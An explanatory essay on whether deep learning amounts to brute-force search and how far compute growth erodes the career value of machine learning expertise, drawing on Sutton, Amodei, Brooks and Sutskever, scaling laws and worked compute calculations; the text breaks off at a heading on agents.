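# Deep learning as brute-force search, and the value of cleverness in machine learning careers

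## What deep learning is, and what counts as brute force or cleverness

Deep learning is a method of building computer programs by training them on examples. The programmer sets up a neural network, a large formula with anything from a few thousand to trillions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs are close to correct. The programmer does not write rules for recognising a face or translating a sentence. Deep learning dominates image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation, and the language models behind current chatbots are also neural networks.

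People in the field often credit this success more to bigger computers and datasets than to insight, and "brute force" is a common phrase for it. This raises a worry that if progress comes mostly from computers and data, unusual talent or twenty years of expertise may give someone a smaller or shorter-lived advantage in a machine learning career than it once did. Whether the worry is justified depends partly on what "brute force" and "cleverness" mean, since each term covers several quite different things.

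### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output goes to units in the next layer. A "deep" network is one with many layers. The network's parameters are its weights and a few other adjustable numbers.

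Training a network means lowering its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The standard method is gradient descent, which can be shown with a network that has a single weight. Suppose the network turns an input x into the prediction w × x, and its one training example has input 2 and correct answer 6. The ideal weight is 3, but training starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 1. The prediction is then 2, the error is −4, and the loss, taken here as the squared error, is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight grows. Here it is 2 × input × error = 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16, and the minus sign means that a larger weight would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small fraction of the gradient called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss drops to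 5.76. The gradient is now −9.6, so the next step adds 0.48, which brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07.

Real networks do this for billions of weights at once. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the gradients in one backward pass through the layers.

Brute-force search in the strict sense means trying very many candidates with little guidance about where to look. For the one-weight network, that would mean computing the loss at w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and keeping the best. Gradient descent has guidance at every step, and researchers disagree about whether it is a kind of search at all. But people also use "brute force" more loosely, for any method that relies on huge amounts of calculation rather than an expert's understanding of the subject. In *The Bitter Lesson*, an influential essay on the power of computation in AI, Sutton (2019) recalls that researchers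 who had tried to build human understanding of chess into programs used the phrase to complain about the search-based machine that beat the world champion in 1997. Michael Nielsen, in notes on that essay, counts both search and learning as "brute force computation" and contrasts them with expert knowledge. In this loose sense deep learning is brute force almost by definition, so calling it that explains little about how training works.

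### Compute and the 6ND rule

"Compute" is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model with N parameters and D training tokens (words or pieces of words), a rule of thumb gives the training compute C:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Computing a prediction takes 2, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains. The backward sweep adds 4 more, because each layer then needs two calculations of that same size. According to *TESSERA v2* (2026), one finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, a result the previous layer needs, and the other finds how the loss depends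 on the layer's own weights.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from Swiss universities with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team's own detailed count is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7 percent more, which is good agreement for a formula with one constant. A single V100, a chip common around 2020, would need about 5,300 years for this training at the working speed assumed in *Estimation*, a guide to such calculations from the research institute Epoch AI. The Apertus team used up to 4,096 newer processors at once.

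Many current models are "mixture-of-experts" networks, in which only some of the parameters process any given token, and only those count towards N. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and 33 trillion training tokens. That gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a figure more than thirty times too high. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

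### Features: who decides what to measure

Suppose a program has to tell a handwritten 1 from a handwritten 7, given the brightness of each pixel. An engineer working in the older style would notice that a 7 has a bar across the top and write a routine to detect it. For each pixel in the upper third of the image, the routine subtracts its brightness from that of the pixel just below. On blank paper, both pixels might have a brightness of 250, so the difference is 0. At the lower edge of a horizontal ink stroke, values of 20 and 250 give a difference of 230. The number of large differences is a hand-engineered feature, a measurement that a person designed and that a learning program receives in place of the pixels. The program then only has to learn how many large differences indicate a 7. A 1 written with a flag at the top can also produce many large differences, so the engineer would need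 another feature to tell the two digits apart.

A neural network for the same job is trained on raw pixels and the correct labels. A unit in its first layer also computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, and with weights of −1 and +1 it would be the engineer's edge detector. But its weights start out random, and gradient descent, rather than an engineer, adjusts them to lower the loss. Later layers combine the results into larger patterns. Researchers call the outcome a learned representation.

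Nobody needs to know about the bar on the 7 any more, but people still collect the images, label them and decide how to wire up the units. According to Sutton, the built-in part in vision has shrunk to convolution, which means applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image should make no difference.

### What a scaling law predicts

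Developers keep paying for larger training runs because the return is fairly predictable. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted their results with this one:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

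L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The term with N is the penalty for limited network size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow.

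*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from one of the DeepMind paper's charts, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For DeepMind's model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is about 1.97. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger network and more tokens, lowers it to about 1.92. A language model's loss reflects the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next, and here the typical probability rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent. That gain looks small for ten times the compute, but the part of the loss above E, which is the only part training can remove, has fallen by a third.

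The word "law" is too strong for these curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models that hold over large but finite ranges. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) argues that the formula above often fits noticeably worse than the alternatives and has little theory behind it. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, so a given drop in loss does not translate directly into a given gain in usefulness.

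### Four things called cleverness

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject a system works on, such as the shape of a 7, how the vocal tract forms a consonant, the grammar of Finnish, or good play in a chess endgame. Learned representations compete most directly with this kind of cleverness, because the system learns what to measure from data instead of relying on people to specify it.

Method knowledge is knowledge of how to design, train and run learning systems. Unlike knowledge of consonants, it carries over from one subject to another. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested their design choices in ablations, experiments that remove or revert components to measure what they contribute, and found that their architecture and training set-up improved efficiency by 30 to 40 percent on small models. DeepSeek's researchers redesigned attention, the part of a language model that relates each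 token to earlier ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the new model needs 27 percent as much compute per token as the company's previous one when handling a million tokens of text.

Engineering skill gets a design to run quickly and correctly on real machines. At DeepSeek, it included writing low-level code so that processors calculate while they are still exchanging data. It also includes avoiding mistakes, which is difficult. For example, the DeepMind team's fit of the scaling formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but their other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that stopped too early because it averaged its errors instead of summing them.

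Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, is skill at choosing questions and experiments and at reading the results. The Chinchilla work is a good example, despite its bug. An earlier study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had led developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the study had used one training schedule for every model, which made shorter training runs look worse than they needed to be. They reran the comparison with schedules matched to the length of each run and found that network size and data should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, and it did better across a large range of tasks. The refitted formula puts Gopher's loss at 2.00 and Chinchilla's at 1.97, so splitting the budget better reduced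 the loss about half as much as multiplying the budget by ten would have.

Judgement also includes knowing what a formula is for. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 4,500 tokens per parameter, which is far above 20. The ratio of 20 minimises the compute used in training, but the developers presumably chose a smaller model because it takes less compute to run after training.

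### Three claims that need separating

Arguments about brute force and careers tend to conflate three claims: that deep learning works by brute force, that its progress came from compute and data, and that the advantage of experts is therefore shrinking. Each claim needs different evidence. Mathematics and experiments on training bear on the first, measurements of how much each change contributed to progress bear on the second, and the third requires looking at who gets results and whom employers pay.

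Whether a method works by brute force is a separate question from whether its progress came from more computing power. A chess program that examines millions of positions is brute force in the strict sense, yet a better rule for discarding hopeless moves can improve it on the same hardware. Gradient descent could be nothing like blind search and still have needed fast chips to be useful. Even gains credited to data and scale can depend on human judgment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, attributes the model's gains mainly to data and scale, with a largely unchanged architecture. But the improvement in data was in "quality and diversity", which required someone to decide what counted as good data.

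Even if the claims about mechanism and history are entirely true, and each new model beats the last only because its training run was bigger, some engineering skills become more valuable as runs grow. An engineer who can cut the cost of any run by 30 percent by avoiding waste saves the company $300,000 on a $1 million run. A few years later, when runs cost $100 million, the same skill saves $30 million, a hundred times as much. The bar detector that another engineer wrote for 7s, however, saves nothing at any budget once a network can learn its own features from enough examples.

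The conclusion about careers also depends on what people are needed for. In economic terms, the waste-cutter's skill is a complement to compute, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. The bar detector was a substitute for compute, and compute got cheap. Experts' advantage shrinks if they mostly supply substitutes for compute. It can also shrink if their skill complements compute but becomes common, because then employers needn't pay extra for it. We can't tell from gradient descent or a scaling law which of these holds, and the answer could easily differ between a phonetician and someone who can keep 4,096 processors busy.

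Data on actual models show the same gap between the claim about history and the claim about people. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025. It attributes 80 to 90 percent of the best-performing models' performance to training compute, which is about as strong a version of the historical claim as anyone defends. Yet models differed widely in how efficiently they turned compute into benchmark scores, even when they came from the same developer: after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. Some of that spread must come from better and worse decisions. But the figure of 41 does not measure the value of skill, because some of the spread comes from fine-tuning and from models built for special purposes,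 and the analysis relied on outside estimates of size and data for several proprietary models.

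## The case that scale makes expertise short-lived

The strongest argument that machine learning expertise is losing its value is that, although a clever method can beat a plain one today, growing computing power will soon let the plain one catch up. Most versions of this argument go back to Sutton's essay.

### Cheaper computation and the bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argues that computation has become exponentially cheaper for decades, yet most researchers work as though they will never have more of it. With a fixed amount of computation, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results, so researchers who need results within one project do this. Soon after the project ends, far more computation becomes available.

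According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the same budget buys 3.3 times as much computing at the end of a three-year project as at the start. The increase is easy to miss because it comes in spurts. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Someone planning a project during the flat stretch could reasonably have treated hardware as fixed.

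Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their knowledge of the subject into a system, which they find satisfying and which always helps at first. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who instead scale up computation through search and learning.

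It is less obvious why correct knowledge would do harm than why its gains would level off. Sutton argues that encoding knowledge takes time away from work on methods that use more compute, and that researchers become committed to the approach they have invested in. His technical reason is that the knowledge complicates a method and makes it worse at using extra compute. The bar detector for handwritten 7s shows one way this can happen. If the learning program receives only the detector's count, a million extra images and a network a hundred times larger won't help it tell a 7 from a 1 with a flag, because the count leaves out the information it needs. The extra images and larger network could help if the program received the raw pixels, which still contain that information.

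Some built-in knowledge remains useful, such as convolution in vision systems, so Sutton's claim that building in knowledge does harm is best read as a strong tendency.

Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as they get more compute. A chess program that searches can use a faster computer to look further ahead. A program that learns can use one to train a larger network on more examples, and in a game it can generate those examples by playing against itself. A program that follows hand-written rules gives the same answers on a faster computer, only sooner. Sutton also thinks the world is too complex for anyone to finish writing those rules, so he expects the pattern to keep repeating.

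The essay's argument lowers the value of domain knowledge and, if anything, raises the value of method knowledge. Sutton asks researchers to build "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity for themselves, and inventing those takes new ideas. In his account of speech recognition, progress required both cheap computation and researchers finding a way to use it. He thinks human knowledge and computation usually conflict in practice, though they need not. He gives no timetable beyond "the long run" and doesn't mention jobs or pay. The essay also doesn't endorse language models, which Sutton has since criticised.

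### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is harder on cleverness. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he restated it in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei regards his hypothesis as basically the same as Sutton's, but he applies it to new techniques as well as to knowledge of a subject. All that cleverness, he told Patel, "doesn't matter very much". He recalled listing seven things that do:

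1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a set goal
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a large network stable during training.

Several of these take skill, including choosing the data and the objective, and numerical stability is a speciality in itself. But the list is short, and none of it is knowledge of the field where the model is applied. On this view, a team that gets these seven things right would not need a phonetician to work on speech or a grandmaster to work on chess.

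Amodei's example for the third item is OpenAI's move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did little for its performance on other kinds. GPT-2, trained on a broad scrape of the internet, began to generalise. He remembers giving it a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it to do.

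Amodei now sees the same thing in reinforcement learning, which developers apply after a language model has learned to predict text. Patel objected that there was no publicly known scaling law for this phase. Amodei answered that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic sees this across a wide variety of tasks. This is first-hand evidence, but Amodei's company depends on scaling continuing to work.

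Patel also asked Amodei why, if scale is enough, companies now build specialised practice environments to teach models individual skills, such as using Slack. Amodei said that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise, as GPT-2 did from broad web text, and never aimed to cover every skill. If he is right, an accountant who designs spreadsheet exercises is helping to train a model that will soon manage without them, but if models generalise unevenly, the demand for accountants will continue. Amodei is a little less sure about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery, than about coding.

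### How long an advantage lasts

An employer pays a machine learning expert for results it couldn't otherwise get. If rivals can get the same results by running an older method on a larger computer, the expert's advantage lasts only until the rivals have that computer.

Suppose someone has a trick with a compute-equivalent gain of g, meaning that the old method would need g times as much compute to match it. Rivals keep using the old method, and their compute grows by a factor of r each year. After t years they have r^t times as much as they started with, so they catch up when r^t = g. Taking logarithms gives

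t = ln g / ln r

Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so r is about 5. The advantage from a trick worth a factor of 3 then lasts ln 3 / ln 5 = 1.10 / 1.61 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6 for the growth rate, which puts the duration between seven and nine and a half months. The advantage shrinks throughout. After four months, rivals need only 1.75 times as much compute to catch up.

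A trick's lifetime grows with the logarithm of its gain, so even a very large gain doesn't last long. The table gives the lifetime in months of three tricks at three growth rates. The smallest gain is about what the Apertus team got from its design choices.

| What r measures | g = 1.35 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar (r = 1.49) | 9 | 33 | 69 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter (r = 2.5) | 4 | 14 | 30 |
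| Frontier training compute (r = 5) | 2 | 8 | 17 |

Falling computing prices, which are Sutton's premise, would by themselves give the factor-of-3 trick a lifetime of nearly three years. Most of the difference between that and eight months comes from rising spending. Epoch AI finds that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain from better chips gives about 5.2, close to the observed growth in compute. In a rereading of Sutton for Econlib, an economist argues that, in practice, people only see that a method scales once investment has loosened the limits on computation. A trick's lifetime therefore depends on investors as well as chipmakers, and it would lengthen if investors became less willing to fund training.

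A trick's useful life could lengthen if compute growth slows. Leading labs have expanded their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown because they started with a modest share of it. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on chip production. At the current growth in chip sales, a trick worth a threefold increase in compute would last 14 months, which is still short compared with the time it takes to become an expert. Over a five-year doctorate, fivefold annual growth multiplies frontier compute by 3,125, so a trick that a student masters in the first year must be extraordinarily good, or improve with scale, to matter at graduation.

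There is a large assumption in all this, which is that the person with the trick never gets more compute. That is roughly true of a professor with a fixed budget, but not of someone at a frontier lab. If the trick's owner also has compute growing by a factor of h a year, the rivals close the gap at a rate of only r / h:

t = ln g / (ln r − ln h)

When both sides' compute grows equally fast, the denominator is zero and the rivals never catch up through compute alone. Even when the rivals' compute grows faster, they can take a long time to overcome the advantage of a good idea. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If they started level, paid the same prices and put the same share of spending into training, but OpenAI had a secret method worth a factor of 3 in compute, Anthropic would need ln 3 / ln (4/3),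 or 3.8 years, to catch up. The eight-month figure applies mainly to people whose compute isn't growing.

### If the trick spreads, grows with scale or gets in the way

In practice, rivals copy the trick instead of waiting 3.8 years. Once they do, the inventor loses the advantage, whether the trick was worth a factor of 3 or 10. The field keeps the gain, since everyone can now train as if they had g times as much compute.

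There is no direct measure of how fast tricks spread. As a rough indication, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, trails closed models by six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. That lag covers only one kind of ability, and it reflects extra compute and independent discovery as well as copied ideas. But if secrets last about that long, a lab that wants to stay ahead through ideas needs a new one roughly twice a year. It therefore has good reason to pay someone who can keep finding new ideas, and much less if all they offer is an idea they found last year.

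A scale-dependent improvement, whose gain changes with the amount of compute, can give its owner a growing lead as the owner's compute grows. Suppose a trick gives a factor of 3 now and its gain doubles whenever its owner's compute grows tenfold. At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so the gain is 6 after 17 months and 12 after 34, provided rivals haven't copied it. For the professor with a fixed budget, the gain stays at 3 while frontier compute rises, and the edge still disappears in eight months. The same idea can therefore be far more valuable to someone inside a large lab, which weakens any argument that treats the value of cleverness as a property of the idea.

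The opposite case is a trick that prevents a system from using more compute, which is what Sutton says built-in knowledge tends to do. Suppose the trick makes a system perform as if it had three times its present compute, but the system can't improve any further as compute grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, the plain method will overtake it in about eight months, and even the richest lab would then have to drop the trick. After two years, the plain method would be using 25 times its present compute, and a lab that had kept the trick would be performing as if it had less than an eighth of its actual compute. If the trick instead let usable compute grow threefold a year, it would stay ahead of the plain method for a little over two years.

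### Scaffolding, and why people keep it

Companies that build products on language models report something like the blocking case on a short timescale. They turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with software called a harness or scaffolding, which includes its tools, its instructions and the loop that keeps it working. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns developers that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Rahul Sengottuvelu, Ramp's chief technology officer, describes removing scaffolding "over and over again" because the model no longer needed it. His colleague Austin Ray adds that whatever would make a product work really well today quickly becomes technical debt, meaning old code that slows later work.

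In a podcast interview excerpted in *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, says a team can either do engineering work to extend a model's capability by perhaps 10 to 20 percent in some area or wait for the next model. His team has a framed copy of "The Bitter Lesson" on the wall.

Ramp's engineers were speaking on the website of Anthropic, which sells models and so has an interest in persuading customers that the next one will solve their problems. Their account is still believable, because people rarely boast about throwing away their own work. But it doesn't show that waiting for a better model is always enough. An engineer at Anthropic found that better prompts and harness design raised Claude's performance well above its baseline, but the gains eventually stopped, so the engineer designed a new structure with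 several agents. Ramp also still has teams write down what they have learned over the years in files that its code-review agent reads. Their knowledge remains useful, but once it is in a file, the company can use it without asking them.

*The Agent-Era Career* applies Sutton's lesson to choosing work, advising software engineers to take on the most ambitious version of a problem. Ramp has a similar rule, and Sengottuvelu's team tries to build for what models will be able to do in three to six months.

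Experts hold on to old methods even though the lesson is well known. Sutton's explanation is partly psychological. Brian Lee, a machine learning engineer quoted by the researcher Finbarr Timbers, says that people have built their careers and organisations around the old method, so they would lose much more than a technique by giving it up.

Job interviews can preserve an old method in the same way. Lee (2025), in *Interviewing for ML/AI Engineers*, describes applying to about 15 companies. One interviewer wanted a chatbot that could answer questions from technical manuals, and seemed to expect a discussion of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the standard version, a program cuts documents into chunks, finds the chunks most similar to the question and pastes them into the model's prompt. Lee proposed letting an agent search the manuals, with similarity search as one of its tools. The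 interview went badly because the questions were about cutting up the text and running similarity search at scale.

Another interviewer wanted a specially trained text classifier and rejected an off-the-shelf language model as too expensive, until Lee calculated that the cost per item was reasonable. By Lee's account, RAG was enormously popular in 2024 and obsolete by 2025. Lee's own answer will probably be out of date by 2027, according to the essay.

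## The case that human skill still decides the result

Lee's interviewers wanted an outdated method, but someone still had to know what should replace it. Most people who think skill decides results in machine learning argue from cases like that. Some say the skill now lies in designing networks, datasets, objectives and training systems, where it used to lie in designing features. Others think the relative importance of skill and scale shifts back and forth over the years, and that people with ideas are now starting to matter more.

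### Where the ingenuity went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton's essay in *A Better Lesson*, about a week after it appeared in 2019. He argues that Sutton counts the human effort that learning saves but leaves out the effort it creates elsewhere. Sutton treats convolution as a small remnant of built-in knowledge, but Brooks considers it the essence of the vision networks that made deep learning famous. People designed it so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Brooks thinks a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

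Brooks's second example is a stop sign with some tape on it, which a network trained for self-driving cars mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would go by the colour, since only the stop sign is red. The network hadn't learned to do this from tens of millions of training images, because the colour of a pixel depends in a complicated way on the colour of the object. An engineer could build in a stage that corrects for this. The alternative is to collect and label a far larger set of images, which Brooks considers just as much a way of putting knowledge in. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that people have dropped out of the process, since they also choose the architecture and training regime and design special chips to run the result. He wants researchers to compare the total cost of each solution, and he thinks every solution so far has needed a great deal of human ingenuity.

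Brooks is right to count the human ingenuity that goes into a network, but whether it helps experts depends on how many tasks the same work can be used for. Suppose an engineer needs six months to build a recogniser by hand for one kind of object, while a general network takes five years to design and then two weeks of labelling for each kind. For a single kind of object, the network takes ten times as much human effort. For a hundred kinds, the hand-built recognisers take 50 years of work and the network takes about nine. When Brooks wrote, most problems needed their own network. Today one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and Meta could leave the architecture of Llama 3 largely unchanged. The ingenuity also tends to come from different people. An expert on colour vision who could have designed the correction stage doesn't automatically become the person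 who plans the dataset.

Hardware trends have also weakened Brooks's argument. He cited computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a chip lengthening from one year to twenty. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar, a slightly different measure, grows 49 percent a year for AI chips, which means it doubles in about 21 months.

Good design can still save a lot of data and compute. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, a dissertation on efficient vision networks, points out that some cases are rare in the real world, so a model has to learn them from few examples however large the dataset is. But Walton also gives an example that counts against convolution, which relies on neighbouring pixels being related. They usually are in a photograph but not in a QR code, where a more flexible design, such as attention, works better. A reader commenting on Brooks's post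 thought that Brooks and Sutton were both right, and that the trick is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. Network designers are paid to work out how to do that, which the reader said isn't at all obvious.

An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon claimed in June 2026 that such skill can multiply progress at fixed compute by up to 10,000. This is an assertion, not a measurement. If it means a compute-equivalent gain, reaching it would take between eight and nine threefold improvements stacked together, which is imaginable for a whole lab over several years but much harder to imagine for one person. The factor of 41 that Mertens and colleagues found between efficient and inefficient models is far smaller, and part of it has nothing to do with skill. Even if roon is right, frontier compute is growing fivefold a year, and at that rate rivals who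 never learned any of the tricks would make up a factor of 10,000 in 5.7 years, which is a long time in this field but much shorter than a career.

### What research ought to reward

Some defenders of cleverness argue about what researchers should value rather than predict who will succeed. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains that most machine learning researchers either chase scores on standard tests or prove theorems about idealised networks. Neither group has to predict what we would see in a real model if a particular idea about how it works were right.

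Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to start from an idea, derive a "signature" that it should leave in the behaviour of real models, and design an experiment to look for it. In his hypothetical example, analysing a single attention layer suggests that a language model sticks more firmly to a prompt's topic when the prompt is longer. The signature is that longer prompts should produce continuations closer in meaning to the prompt. To test this, a researcher takes 200 documents from a private collection, so that the models can't have memorised them, and cuts out prompts of 10 to 200 tokens. Several freely available models continue the prompts, as does an older kind of network without attention, which serves as a control. A flat or falling trend would refute the idea. A small university group could run the whole experiment.

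He expects that reviewers would reject such a paper today because they take size and complexity as signs of depth, a tendency he calls the "complexity premium". If he's right, it is bad news for anyone hoping to make a career out of ideas alone, at least until reviewers change their habits.

The paper doesn't try to measure what has driven progress, and some of its examples support the opposing view. It classes AlexNet (the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012), GPT-3 and Chinchilla as benchmark-driven engineering, yet they are among the results that changed the field most. It also acknowledges that researchers can unconsciously tune a custom experiment until it confirms their preferred explanation, whereas a standard benchmark is harder to manipulate. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks explicit predictions and negative controls can deal with that problem. But a lab about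 to spend $100 million also wants to know whether an effect found in small models will matter in large ones, and these methods can't show that.

Vladimir Vapnik, who co-invented the support vector machine, an older method with firmer mathematical foundations, had made a harsher complaint at a 2015 conference in Berlin. According to KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?*, a report by the researcher Zachary Lipton, Vapnik suggested that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not. In his own career the devil had always appeared as brute force, and he thought big data and deep learning resembled it. He acknowledged their impressive results on practical problems but thought they distracted from the real task of understanding the mechanism of learning. He compared that task to building a Stradivarius, and deep learning practitioners to violinists, who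 can play beautifully without formally understanding what they are doing.

Even if Vapnik is entirely right about this, deep learning could still offer clever people excellent careers. His objection matters to someone who wants to enter the field to understand learning, and who might be miserable running ever larger experiments. But it doesn't help people work out whether unusual ability will still give them an advantage.

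Lipton, a deep learning researcher, had already answered the scientific complaint on empirical grounds. He argued that when there is enough data to remove the danger of overfitting, researchers can find out whether a method works by trying it, and far more methods may work than mathematics could have guaranteed. But he took seriously Vapnik's point that a baby doesn't need billions of labelled examples, so people who rely on them may be missing something fundamental about learning.

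### Sutskever's age of research

A decade later, Ilya Sutskever turned that worry into a prediction. Sutskever helped create AlexNet and GPT-3, co-founded OpenAI, and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tinkered and looked for interesting results, and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment. They knew that more data and compute would produce a better model, whereas nobody can promise what a team of researchers will find. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore thought the field was going back to research, "just with big computers".

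Sutskever argued that ideas have replaced compute as the scarce ingredient. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but could only demonstrate them on a scale too small to convince anyone. By 2025 compute was abundant, but every company was doing the same thing, so there were more companies than ideas. Trying a new idea also doesn't take the largest computer in the world. AlexNet used two graphics processors (GPUs), and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Sutskever guessed that those 64 would equal about two current GPUs.

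Sutskever mainly wants a new idea to fix the fact that models generalise much worse than people. He described two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find. He had also seen a coding model fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so this example is more dated than his argument.

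He also described his research taste in unusually concrete terms, as a sense of how AI ought to work that he gets from looking for simplicity and for the right lessons from the brain. This sense matters most when an experiment fails. The idea may be wrong, or there may be a bug in the code, and the researcher can't tell which from the data alone. Someone with a well-founded conviction that the approach has to work will keep debugging.

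Patel objected that the transformer became important because people kept testing it with more compute and it kept working. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history, but said SSI had raised $3 billion and, unlike its rivals, didn't need to use most of its compute to serve customers. Patel mentioned public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, and Sutskever replied that large labs split their compute among many projects. He conceded that much more compute helps in building the best system, especially when everyone is using the same approach.

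He soon qualified the prediction too. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports his clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements, though something important would still be missing. In July 2026 SSI arranged to get access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing platform (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). An article on the Chinese site Huxiu, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion and the expected increase in SSI's compute at about tenfold. Sutskever said the reason was that SSI now had research worth scaling.

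That fits his view that the idea comes first and the compute later. It also fits the scale view, since it means that even one of the most successful researchers needs an enormous computer to turn an idea into a leading system. Sutskever has an interest in persuading investors that ideas are the bottleneck, because SSI has had less money than its competitors. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion and might soon unveil its product, so outsiders still had nothing to judge his ideas by.

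Even if they work, Sutskever doesn't expect one company to keep them to itself. He thinks the first success will show competitors that something different is possible, and that they will then try to work out how it's done.

### When agents do the engineering

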